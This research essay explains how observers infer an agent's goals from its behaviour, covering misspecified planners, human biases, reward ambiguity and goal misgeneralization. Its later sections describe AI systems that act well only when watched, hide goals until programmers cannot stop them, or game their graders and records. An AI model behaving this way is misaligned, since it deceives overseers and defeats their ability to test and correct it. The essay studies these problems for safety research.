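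Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the answer depends on which planner the observer assumes. The assumption of perfect choice tolerates no error. But an observer who assumes the Boltzmann formula will infer a goal with the right best policies for that environment as long as the agent takes its best moves more often than any others, even if the true frequencies follow some other rule. The inferred goal will also rank all the other policies correctly only if the formula is right except for the value of β.

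The assumption that an agent chooses its best move most often is much weaker than perfect rationality, but the parcel-avoider still violates it, and so do many people. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model can predict this person's smoking very well and still infer the wrong goal.

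The observer must also know how much the agent discounts the future. Suppose a robot gets 900 points for entering a room and loses 1,000 on leaving it one step later. If each step of delay reduces a gain or loss to 90% of its value, the two cancel out, and the robot has no reason to seek or avoid the room. An observer who assumes 91% will calculate a net loss of 10 points per visit, and will reject the true rewards on seeing the robot wander in and out. If the rewards were 100 times as large, the calculated loss would be 1,000 points per visit.

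Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, can greatly distort the inferred reward function in any environment where moves make a difference. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite ways). If the observer assumes the wrong discount rate, or is slightly wrong about where moves lead, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. These are worst cases, and the proofs use rewards that nearly cancel, like those in the example. They note that an observer with good reason to exclude such rewards may be able to avoid the problem.

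Villin and colleagues give a more encouraging guarantee for one kind of mistake. They assume that the agent acts exactly as their model predicts for a reward function slightly different from its real one. This could describe a person who is a little confused about the task, or whose choices are more random than the observer thinks. The inferred goal then works about as well in new environments as the agent does, apart from the usual error due to limited data. The guarantee does not apply to a parcel-avoider that always picks its worst option, because it acts as the model predicts for the opposite of its real reward function.

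An observer could also watch the agent learn, and count as mistakes the moves that it gives up with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who assumes only that the agent's regret, its loss compared with choosing well from the start, becomes negligible on average. The paper shows that this observer can work out the agent's preferred move in each state, but nothing general about how it ranks the others. Stronger assumptions, such as Boltzmann choice, allow the observer to infer more. Even the weaker assumption rules out a robot that dislikes parcels but gets better with practice at ending up with them.

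### Learning the planner from known goals

Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks where we already know the goal. If we know that a robot wants the charger today and see it go to the charger, we have evidence that it doesn't pick its worst option. If it goes to the parcel tomorrow, when we don't know its goal, we can infer that it wants the parcel.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated agents in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned perfectly. The others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation in one of two ways, and each of the six also had a version that chose partly at random. A neural network learned the planner, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards in new mazes. They measured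 how much of the possible reward someone would collect by acting on the inferred goal. These are the averages over all 12 agents:

| How the program arrived at a planner | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| Learned it from 7,000 examples with known goals | 89.5% |
| Started from perfect choice, then adjusted planner and goals together | 86.4% |
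| Learned planner and goals together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row shows the theorem's effect in practice. The program that started from scratch inferred almost worthless goals, even though it predicted the moves of all 12 agents in altered mazes better than any other program. For the perfect planner, it got 72.4% of moves right, against 63.6% for the program that started from perfect choice.

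The results for learned planners were also mixed. When Shah and colleagues replaced the neural network with an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect choice, the inferred goals yielded 87.5% to 98.9% of the possible reward for the six agents without added randomness. Planners learned from known goals yielded 81.0% to 91.8%. The researchers concluded that the network's inaccuracy had reduced the reward more than learning the biases had increased it. But for two of the agents that chose partly at random, the exact calculation yielded only 8.7%, while learned planners did well.

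In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner and train a program on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The method can use behaviour however bad it is, and even behaviour that isn't an attempt at the task, such as pointing at an object. With enough examples, it makes the best inferences that the behaviour allows, and it came close to the highest possible score on the maze test.

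The theorem doesn't rule out either method, because both use information about goals that isn't in the moves. Both also assume that the agent plans the same way in the new tasks as in the old ones. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different kinds of task. Someone must also supply the known goals. An experimenter can do this by paying people to reach a certain square, but nobody can look up what a person wants from their career.

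### Modelling particular biases

Psychologists have described many human biases in detail, and an observer can build some of them into the planner. Evans and colleagues built in false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. If a reward loses value in proportion to 1/(1 + delay in days), then $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the same person now prefers to wait the extra day, but will switch to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

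In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person looking for somewhere to eat in a small town goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers that they prefer doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because they may have set out for it and given in to temptation when passing the doughnut shop. People reason similarly. When 120 participants saw someone who had twice gone to the café walk towards it again but turn off at the doughnut shop, they rated temptation as the best explanation.

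Knowing about a bias can even make an agent's goal easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone choosing whether to risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person would avoid the hole whichever reward was larger, so their move wouldn't show which they preferred, but an optimist would take the risk and head for the larger one.

But assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that can explain this behaviour only by hyperbolic discounting may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

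*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) shows how easily such errors go unnoticed. It considers drivers who don't attend to everything on the road. A model that assumes full attention can try to explain their driving by adding a bonus for crossing patches of ice, and a separate one for ice between traffic cones. It then mistakes a driver's failure to notice the ice for a preference for crossing it.

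Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a result much like Armstrong and Mindermann's for a far narrower set of planners. People compare two answers from a chatbot, and the logarithm of the odds that they choose the first is

default + attention × (value of the first − value of the second)

The default is any tendency to pick an answer for reasons other than its value, such as its length. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, so the log-odds of choosing A are about 0.4. If attention is 1 and there is no default, A is better by 0.4. But the votes would be the same if B were better by 1 and the default favoured A by 1.4. For any values, some set of defaults would produce the same votes, and collecting more votes would only make the estimate of 60% more precise.

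Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even without defaults. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the difference between B and C is easy to see while A's advantages are subtle. A beats both B and C in 60% of votes, but B beats C in 88%. Most voters favour the better answer in each pair. Yet if each pair gets equally many votes, the standard method, which gives each answer a single score, ranks B above A because B's large win over C outweighs A's two narrow wins. Xing found signs of this problem in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, which contained more cycles of preference than chance would explain.

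An observer who can intervene is better able to tell goals from mistakes. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) concerns people who learn more from results they like than from results they don't. An observer who only watches can't distinguish a person with this bias from an unbiased person in an environment where the rewards are on a different scale. An observer who sets the rewards knows their scale and can tell the two apart, but only after limiting the possible planners to a particular kind of learner. Without that limit, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to interventions as much as to watching.

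### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the goal or the planner that can't be deduced from observations. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some of these assumptions. For instance, most people assume that someone who drops a glass and swears didn't mean to drop it.

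Lewis's principles of rationalization and charity are assumptions of this kind. Rationalization rules out the parcel-avoider, because its desires give it no good reason for its moves. One could also argue that the avoider was never a real possibility, since a desire that an agent always acts against isn't a desire. It seems right to dismiss so extreme a case, but this doesn't help determine whether the smoker smokes out of preference or weakness.

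Sometimes a modest assumption is enough to tell goals from mistakes. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a program that learns a reward function from several people's judgements, along with how far to trust each person. If a person's level of trust is negative, the program reverses their judgements. Reversing both the reward function and everyone's level of trust leaves the predictions unchanged, just as with the two robots. The program needs most of the people to be reliable, and its search needs a suitable starting point. A reliable majority is often a reasonable assumption, but the judgements themselves can't confirm it.

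### Looking inside the agent

An observer who can open the box has more to go on. Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access:

- **Black-box access** allows the observer to run the agent in any environment and record its moves.
- **White-box access** also reveals the algorithm that produces the moves, including its parts and how they connect.
- **Structured white-box access** adds labels that correctly identify parts of the algorithm as beliefs, preferences and so on.

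Knowing every move an agent would make doesn't determine its algorithm, since many algorithms produce the same moves. Even the full algorithm doesn't determine the agent's preferences, because one can label its parts in many ways. For example, one could label nearly the whole program "planner" and apply "preferences" to a part that carries no meaningful information, which amounts to the rote pair again.

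Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show what looking inside an agent can add to watching its moves. Alice has a strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money, in which case her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, in which case her algorithm estimates that chance from his behaviour, which suggests he holds the winning pair, and calls if it is below 50%.

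We could tell the two apart by reading the algorithm, as long as the part labelled "chance of winning" actually estimates that. We could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. If she then folds her winning hands, most of us would say she wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this conclusion assumes she is trying to get what she wants.

Armstrong suggests adding assumptions about what each label means, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Under that assumption, a part of Alice's algorithm that changes whenever Bob raises an eyebrow is more likely to hold a belief about his cards than a wish to lose to him. Such an assumption excludes many labellings, but it would not separate the two robots. Suppose we open one and find that it stores −1 for the parcel and 0 for the charger, and picks the lower number. To decide which robot it is, we would have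 to know whether the numbers are rewards or costs. If they are rewards, it is the parcel-avoider, making the worst choice every time. But engineers often write programs that store costs and choose the lowest, so it could also be the robot that wants the parcel.

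## How well do inferred goals predict moves in untried contexts?

A robot that stores −1 for the parcel and 0 for the charger, and goes to whichever has the lower number, will go to the parcel whether the numbers are costs or rewards. An observer needs to know which they are to help the robot, but not to predict its moves, because both readings give the same prediction in every context. Other ambiguities are harmless in the contexts the observer has tried but lead to wrong predictions in new ones.

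### Which ambiguities matter

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test. Let f(R) be the data that an agent with reward function R would produce, and g(R) the answer to whatever question the observer is asking. All the reward functions that produce the same data form a class, and the data can't distinguish its members. The ambiguity is harmless if the whole class gives the same answer:

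if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Suppose the observer has seen the robot take the parcel over the charger, and either item over nothing. If the parcel is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, the charger could be worth 0.2 or 0.8:

| Choice | Charger worth 0.2 | Charger worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel or charger | parcel | parcel |
| Charger or nothing | charger | charger |
| Charger for certain, or a 50% chance of the parcel | gambles | takes the charger |

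The data are enough to predict the first two choices but not the third. A cleverer analysis wouldn't help, because any method produces the same result from identical data.

Skalse and colleagues compared how much ambiguity many kinds of data leave about an agent's goal. The moves of an agent that always acts optimally leave more than almost any other kind. But finding the best policy for the same environment takes little information, and nearly all the kinds of data they studied provide enough. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the observer wants to use the inferred goal in a different environment.

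### When the environment's rules change

Potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a room and takes it back afterwards, is a good example of an ambiguity that can stop being harmless. Give each state *s* a number Φ(s), and change the reward for going from *s* to the next state *s′* as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The bonuses cancel along the way, so they change the total for every route from a given starting point by the same amount, and the best route is still the best. The room that gave 900 points on entry and took away 1,000 one step later is an example, with γ = 0.9 and Φ = 1,000 for that room. We can't tell from the robot's moves whether it has those rewards or is indifferent to the room.

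Now suppose the robot's battery ages and each run becomes more likely to end early, so γ falls to 0.8. At the moment of entry, the later loss now counts for only 800 points. A robot with the shaped rewards gains 100 points per visit and will go out of its way to enter the room, while the indifferent robot won't. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a tiny change in the discount factor can have this effect, just as a tiny error about it can mislead the observer.

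If the discount factor stays the same and only the layout changes, shaping remains harmless as long as the bonus is attached to the room. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the bonus may be attached to the move instead. For example, an observer who scores each door may credit the left door with the 900 points for the room behind it. If somebody then swaps the rooms, the left door keeps the credit and the prediction is wrong. In the extreme case, the inferred reward is for making the moves the agent used to make, so the observer predicts that the agent will keep making them whatever has changed.

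Fu and colleagues address this problem by making the inferred reward depend only on the state. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment meets a technical condition, the inferred reward leads to the right policy under any rules of movement. They also prove that a reward function must depend only on the state to work under all such rules. In their experiments, rewards learned this way still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour after large changes to the environment, whereas methods that ignored shaping failed.

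Skalse and Abate give an example of what can happen without that restriction. An agent walks on a slippery grid whose edges join up, so it can keep going in any direction. When it tries to go right, it ends up straight to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other directions work in the same way. Suppose its reward depends on where it ends up:

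| Where the step takes it | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 3 | −3 |
| Diagonally right | 0 | 3 |
| Straight left | −3 | 3 |
| Diagonally left | 0 | −3 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under either goal, trying to go right earns 1 point on average, trying to go left loses 1, and the other two directions earn nothing. An agent with either goal will therefore always try to go right. If the floor dries and every step goes where the agent intends, an agent with the first goal will keep going right, while one with the second will go left.

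Skalse and Abate prove that, for any policy the observer has seen, some goals that fit it are as far apart as two goals can be under the new rules, even if those rules differ from the old ones only slightly and in only one state.

These are worst cases. An agent that loves sliding diagonally to the right and hates going straight there seems implausible, and the example no longer works if rewards can depend only on the state and the move. But nothing the agent did on the slippery floor counts against the second goal. An observer has to reject it on other grounds or see how the agent moves on a dry floor.

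Observing the agent under several sets of rules also helps. For example, Rolland and colleagues worked out a policy for new wind patterns from four known ones. Perfect transfer is unrealistic when the observer has finite data, so *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires only that the best policy for the inferred goal be nearly best for the true goal under every set of rules in a given range.

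### A known goal and an unknown world model

In all these examples, the agent understood the new rules. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict without knowing what the agent believes about those rules. They first assume the observer knows the agent's goal.

The agent is assumed to make the move that its world model predicts will bring the most utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer has a record of the agent's moves and their results in one domain, such as one clinic and its patients. The agent is also assumed to be "grounded" in that domain, meaning that its world model gives the right probabilities for the results of every move there. This is plausible for an agent that has had a lot of practice. The agent may believe anything about other domains that is consistent with what happens in this one.

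Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability in a new situation:

- The agent is **weakly predictable** if the observer can rule out at least one move, because some other move is better according to every world model that the agent might have.
- The agent is **strongly predictable** if the observer can rule out every move except one.

When there are only two moves, these amount to the same thing.

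Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease. Blood pressure also affects recovery. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and the AI can't tell which kind it is treating:

| Kind of patient | Natural blood pressure | With treatment 0 | With treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | stays ill | recovers |
| 2 | low | stays ill | recovers |
| 3 | low | recovers | stays ill |
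| 4 | high | recovers | recovers |
| 5 | low | stays ill | stays ill |

Treatment 1 cures three kinds of patient out of five and treatment 0 cures two, so the AI prefers treatment 1. A doctor then asks it to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at the high level. For kinds 1 and 4 this changes nothing. Nobody has seen how the other three respond when their blood pressure is high, so the AI could believe either of the following:

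| Kind of patient | First world model | Second world model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | neither treatment works | only treatment 0 works |
| 3 | only treatment 1 works | only treatment 0 works |
| 5 | only treatment 1 works | only treatment 0 works |

In the first model, treatment 1 now cures 80% of patients and treatment 0 cures 20%. In the second, treatment 1 cures 40% and treatment 0 cures 80%. Both models fit everything that happened before, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, even knowing that it wants patients to recover.

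### Ruling out a move

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem shows when the observer can do better. Suppose the change fixes some variable, such as blood pressure, at the value *z*. To find out whether the agent might make move *d\**, the observer compares it with another move *d*, assuming the worst about *d* and the best about *d\**. Where the variable already had the value *z*, the recorded results still apply. Everywhere else, the observer assumes that *d* always fails and *d\** always succeeds. If *d* still comes out ahead, the agent won't choose *d\**:

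E_d[Y | z] × P_d(z) − (E_d\*[Y | z] × P_d\*(z) + 1 − P_d\*(z)) > 0

P_d(z) is how often the variable had the value *z* when the agent made move *d*, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. If no move *d* satisfies the condition, the observer can't rule out *d\**, because some world model that fits the record would favour it.

This version is for an agent that perceives nothing relevant before it moves. If it first perceives *c*, such as the patient's age, the observer needs three numbers for each move: *q*, how often *c* and *z* occurred together; *m*, the average utility when they did; and *r*, how often the variable had a value other than *z*. The condition becomes

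m_d × q_d / (q_d + r_d) − (m_d\* × q_d\* + r_d\*) / (q_d\* + r_d\*) > 0

The change might also affect *c*, so the denominators allow for *c* appearing in any case where the variable used to have a different value.

In the medical example, treatment 1 cures at least kinds 1 and 4, or 40% of patients. Treatment 0 cures at most kind 4 and the three unknown kinds, or 80%. The AI's preference gap, the expected utility of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0, could therefore be as low as −0.4. But treatment 0 might cure only 20% while treatment 1 cures everyone, so the reverse gap, treatment 0 minus treatment 1, could be as low as −0.8. Since both numbers are negative, the AI could choose either treatment. The record still narrows the possibilities, because without it both gaps could have been as low as −1.

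The formula also shows how familiar the new situation has to be. If neither treatment affects blood pressure, the observer can't rule out a treatment unless more than half of the original patients had high blood pressure, and only 40% did. If 90% had it, and treatment 1 cured 80% of them while treatment 0 cured 20%, the left-hand side would be 0.72 − (0.18 + 0.1) = 0.44, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

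The theorem requires results for every move, including the ones the agent normally avoids, so Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent sometimes makes each of them, perhaps while exploring before it settles on a policy. This excludes data from a fully deterministic policy. If an AI had only ever prescribed treatment 1, there would be no results for treatment 0. The observer could get them by prescribing treatment 0 to some patients, but would then have to assume that the AI also knew the treatment's effects.

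### What more information adds

Testing the agent in more domains narrows the possibilities. Suppose the new patients will all have high blood pressure and a low-salt diet, but only 20% of the original patients had both, which is too few to rule out either treatment. Suppose the AI has also worked in a hospital that puts everyone on a low-salt diet, where 70% of patients have high blood pressure. If one treatment cures at least 43 percentage points more of the patients with high blood pressure than the other, the observer can rule out the worse treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that combining domains gives tighter bounds, and the observer can take the worst case for one move from one domain and the best case for another move from a different domain.

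Knowledge of causes can also help. Among patients with naturally high blood pressure, treatment 1 cured everyone and treatment 0 cured half. If the observer and the AI both knew that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, they could infer that these rates also apply to patients whose high blood pressure came from the drug. The observer could then predict that the AI would choose treatment 1 for them.

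If the AI learns only that something about patients' blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any move. Bellot and colleagues prove that this holds however much data the observer has, because the AI might imagine a change that favours any of the moves. Partial information may not be enough either. If the observer and the AI know that 90% of the new patients have high blood pressure, but not why, the bounds for those patients are roughly −0.55 and −1.

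Small errors in the AI's beliefs also widen the bounds. If its probabilities for the original clinic could be wrong by up to 0.1 in total, the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 become −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI doesn't notice small differences in utility, the observer can rule something out only when one treatment beats the other by more than the smallest difference the AI notices.

### When the agent pursues a proxy

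The medical AI's goal might differ from what the observer measures. Suppose the observer judges recovery by a blood test, while the AI's goal uses another standard of health. If at least 90% of the recoveries in the blood test also count as recoveries by the AI's standard, then treatment 1 must succeed by that standard in at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of cases. Treatment 0 might succeed in all of them. The bounds become −0.64 and −0.82, and if the observer doesn't know how the two standards are related, both fall to −1. Bellot and colleagues note that the observer needs to know this relationship only for the original domain, because the bounds already allow for any relationship elsewhere.

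In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every training context. The goals they consider have no reliable connection outside training. Suppose that in some context outside training, every policy that is best for the second goal is very bad for the first. A training method that selects only for good performance may then produce an agent that competently pursues the second goal in that context.

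One example is a program that learns from an engineer's labels, all of them right, to judge whether code is correct. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" lead to the same answers until the program meets a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The proof shows that a program could learn the second goal, but we need experiments to find out how likely that is.

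### What the CoinRun program was after

In the best-known experiments, which used CoinRun, "get the coin" explained a program's moves until Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. A careless observer might have missed the failure, because the program still often got the coin. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), it did so in 59.13% of levels with the coin in a random place. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, because the coin is often on the way. The small difference may be due to the trained program's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than to any interest in coins.

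The rival hypothesis, "move right", did predict the program's behavior correctly in a new context. Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall at the end of the level with one that the program could walk through, and the program went through it all 114 times it got there. The part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest estimate just before the wall. An observer who had looked inside and taken that part for the goal would have predicted that the program would stop there.

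Other programs also had goals that their training left open:

- One had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials), so it was following colour more than shape.
- Another earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It had trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it tended to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

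Langosco and colleagues distinguish these failures from a loss of skill. In a simple grid, they moved the target and used the comparison of agents with devices to classify the resulting behavior. A policy that went straight to the target's old position was almost certainly an agent, while one that got stuck when its own starting point changed had only a 7% probability of being one. An observer who works out the first policy's real goal can predict where it will go next.

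More varied training often corrected the goal. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun program far more likely to go for it. In the experiments for *Goal Misgeneralization*, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the program to learn to find coins anywhere. A maze program needed more variation. After training with cheese that was always in the top right corner, it went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers trained it with the cheese at various places near the corner, it continued to rely on location until those places covered quite a large area.

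*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a training method that tries to minimize the program's worst shortfall on any level, so that rare but revealing levels count for more. The researchers also checked whether programs that did badly had the wrong goal or had become incompetent. In the levels with keys and chests, for example, the program could never reach more than three chests, so carrying more than three keys was a sign that it cared too much about keys. The results suggested that the programs had kept their skills and were using them to pursue the wrong goal.

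### Goals that switch with the context

All these explanations give the agent one goal that applies everywhere. But the robot that goes to the parcel when the lamp is lit and to the charger when it is dark might have two goals that alternate, or a single goal, "parcels in the light, chargers in the dark". To find out which, the observer could wait until the lamp is lit and offer the robot an extra parcel now in return for giving up the charger when it is next dark. If the robot has the single goal and values the charger more than the parcel, it will refuse, whereas a robot with alternating goals will accept because it cares only about parcels while the lamp is lit.

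*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished online dialogue, applies the distinction to AI systems that could carry out a six-month research project. Matt, one of its two authors, argues that such a system must be able to work towards goals, but which ones it works towards, if any, could depend on the context. It might choose its experiments very well and never consider breaking into a server to get more computing power, even if it knew how. Someone who inferred that it wants to finish the project could then explain its choice of experiments, but would wrongly predict the break-in.

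Matt's co-author expects the goal to carry over to new contexts. New research constantly presents unfamiliar obstacles, so a system that is good at it must have learned a general habit of noticing what it lacks and finding a way to get it. Getting more computing power is another use of that habit. The co-author claims that any really original project would contain more than ten steps less like the system's training than the break-in would be.

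Matt replies that habits don't always generalise as widely as one would expect. Some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, can't name her son. Matt also imagines training a system to answer "blah" whenever "blah" appears in the prompt, and is more than 80% confident that it would learn a simple rule for those prompts instead of searching for ways to produce the word. The co-author suggests that the system might equally find "blah" beautiful or fear punishment for leaving it out, but later accepts Matt's view of the single-word case. They still disagree about longer patterns of behaviour. The co-author thinks that a system trained into a narrow style of research might, after six months of doing research and reading other people's, notice that it rarely had certain kinds of idea and try to correct that.

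The two views make the same predictions about ordinary research, so a record of successful projects doesn't favour either. To tell the views apart, an observer would have to block the usual methods, leave an unusual one open, and see whether the system used it. A single failure to use it wouldn't show much, because the system may not have noticed it.

### Outside the tested range

If an observer tests an inferred goal in 300 contexts drawn at random from those the agent will face, and it predicts the agent's move in all of them, the observer can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 1% of contexts drawn the same way. This guarantee doesn't cover contexts from anywhere else. For example, testing on a thousand CoinRun levels with the coin at the end doesn't show whether the inferred goal would predict the agent's moves when the coin is in the middle.

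Untried contexts often give the agent new options. Suppose a delivery robot's goal is for the computer to list parcels as delivered. While the robot can only carry parcels, the best way to get them listed is to deliver them, so "it wants the parcels to arrive" predicts every move. If someone then connects the robot to the computer, it can mark parcels as delivered without delivering them. The robot's goal and its way of choosing haven't changed, but the two goals that used to favor the same moves now favor different ones. Making an agent more capable has a similar effect, since it can then find existing options it had never thought of.

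The observer can deal with such changes without identifying the agent's goal, by listing the goals and world models that still fit and working out what each predicts in the new context. If they all predict the same move, it doesn't matter which is correct. If the predictions differ, the new context is a good one to test next, preferably in a setting where a wrong guess would do little harm. This check can fail if the list leaves out the correct goal, and nobody would have listed "get the coin, unless it is in the middle of the level" before seeing it happen. It would also miss a hidden trigger like the combination lock's, or an agent that recognises tests and deliberately behaves differently in them.

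## What changes when the agent can tell that it is being tested?

An agent can behave differently in tests only if it can detect some sign that it is in one, such as a camera, an unusually tidy room, or a question that nobody would ask in earnest. Because a context includes everything the agent could use to choose its move, any such sign makes the test a different context from the real situation it stands in for. The observer therefore can't predict the agent's moves in real situations from its moves in tests without assuming something about how the two sets of contexts are related.

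Arbital's *Context disaster* describes how an agent could make its own tests misleading. In the example, an AI whose goal is to produce smiles realizes that it could produce more of them by giving people heroin, but that its programmers would change its goal if it tried. It therefore behaves as they would like until they can no longer stop it, so it passes every test before then.

### A camera with a light

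Suppose the room with the two doors has a camera, and a red light on the camera is lit whenever it is recording. One robot wants the parcel. Another wants the observer to conclude that it wants the parcel, perhaps because the observer scraps robots that don't, and apart from that it prefers the charger. We can call the first robot sincere and the second an imitator. With the items behind different doors, they behave like this:

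| Camera light | Sincere robot | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| On | goes to the parcel | goes to the parcel |
| Off | goes to the parcel | goes to the charger |

The light comes on whenever the observer watches, so the observer's log contains only trials with the light on and is the same for both robots, however many trials it holds. An ordinary lamp that affected the robot's choice would be much easier to deal with, because the observer could watch with the lamp on and with it off. The observer may assume that the light makes no difference to the robot, but the log can't support that assumption.

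Covering the light while leaving the camera running would provide the missing evidence. If the imitator takes a dark light to mean that nobody is recording, it will go to the charger, and the observer will see it. This works only as long as the robot has no other sign that it is being recorded and doesn't suspect the trick.

### When imitation stops working

Now suppose the robot does suspect, and can't tell whether the camera is recording. Tests and real deliveries are then the same context, so a deterministic robot must make the same move in both. Which move the imitator makes depends on how likely it thinks a recording is. Let a favourable verdict from the observer be worth 10 to it and the charger 1, and let *p* be its probability that the camera is on. Going to the parcel is worth 10*p*, so the imitator does that if

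10p > 1

or in other words if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a recording. Below 10% it goes to the charger, in tests as well, and exposes itself. Above 10% it fetches the parcel every time, including on real deliveries. The observer still doesn't know its goal, but the tests predict its moves correctly until something lowers its estimate of *p*.

The observer can also discourage imitation by putting a pile of chargers behind the other door. Suppose the parcel is worth 20 to the sincere robot, the verdict is worth 10 to the imitator, and each charger is worth 1 to either robot. With five chargers in the pile, both robots go to the parcel. With 25, both go to the chargers. With 15, the sincere robot still goes to the parcel, but the imitator takes the chargers because they are worth more to it than the verdict. Only piles of between 10 and 20 separate the two. If the verdict were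 worth 30 to the imitator, it would copy the sincere robot whatever the size of the pile. The economist Michael Spence found a similar condition for job applicants in 1973. A degree distinguishes able workers from the rest only if getting one isn't worthwhile for the rest.

### Customers who know what their choices are for

Economists have studied this problem in people for decades, because people often know that someone will use their choices against them. Soviet planners raised a factory's target after a good year, so managers had a reason to produce less than they could. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it also distorts inferences about what people want.

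Suppose a monthly service is worth €10 a month to a customer. The seller doesn't know this and offers it for €8 in January. The customer knows that anyone who buys will go on paying €8 for the rest of the year, and that the seller will offer it for €4 from February to anyone who refuses. A customer who buys gains €2 a month for 12 months, or €24. A customer who refuses gains nothing in January and then €6 a month for 11 months, or €66, so the customer refuses. A customer to whom the service is worth only €5 a month also refuses, so the seller can't tell the two apart. The seller could have told them apart if the service had been sold only in January, because then only the first customer would have bought it.

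Experimenters try to avoid this with what economists call incentive-compatible rules, which make an honest answer the most profitable one. In a method that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964, the owner of a mug names the lowest price they would accept for it. The experimenter then draws a price at random and buys the mug at that price if it is at least as high as the owner's. If the mug is worth €6 to the owner, naming €8 could make them miss a sale at €7, and naming €4 could force them to sell at €5. The owner does best by naming €6, because the answer decides only whether they sell at the drawn price.

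But the rule makes honesty the best choice only if nothing else depends on the answer. An owner who expects to buy more mugs from the same experimenter has a reason to name a lower price. The seller of the monthly service could solve the problem by promising in January to ignore the customer's choice when setting later prices, if the customer believed the promise. An observer who tests a robot to decide whether to keep it can't promise to ignore the result, because the purpose of the test is to make that decision.

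### Teaching a model what its grader wants

An imitator can also be wrong about what the observer wants to see. Suppose both robots read and believe a false notice on the wall saying that the inspectors now prefer robots that fetch chargers. When the camera light is on, the sincere robot still goes to the parcel, but the imitator goes to the charger.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used false beliefs in this way to study language models. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores its outputs to produce the reward. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both motives lead to the same moves.

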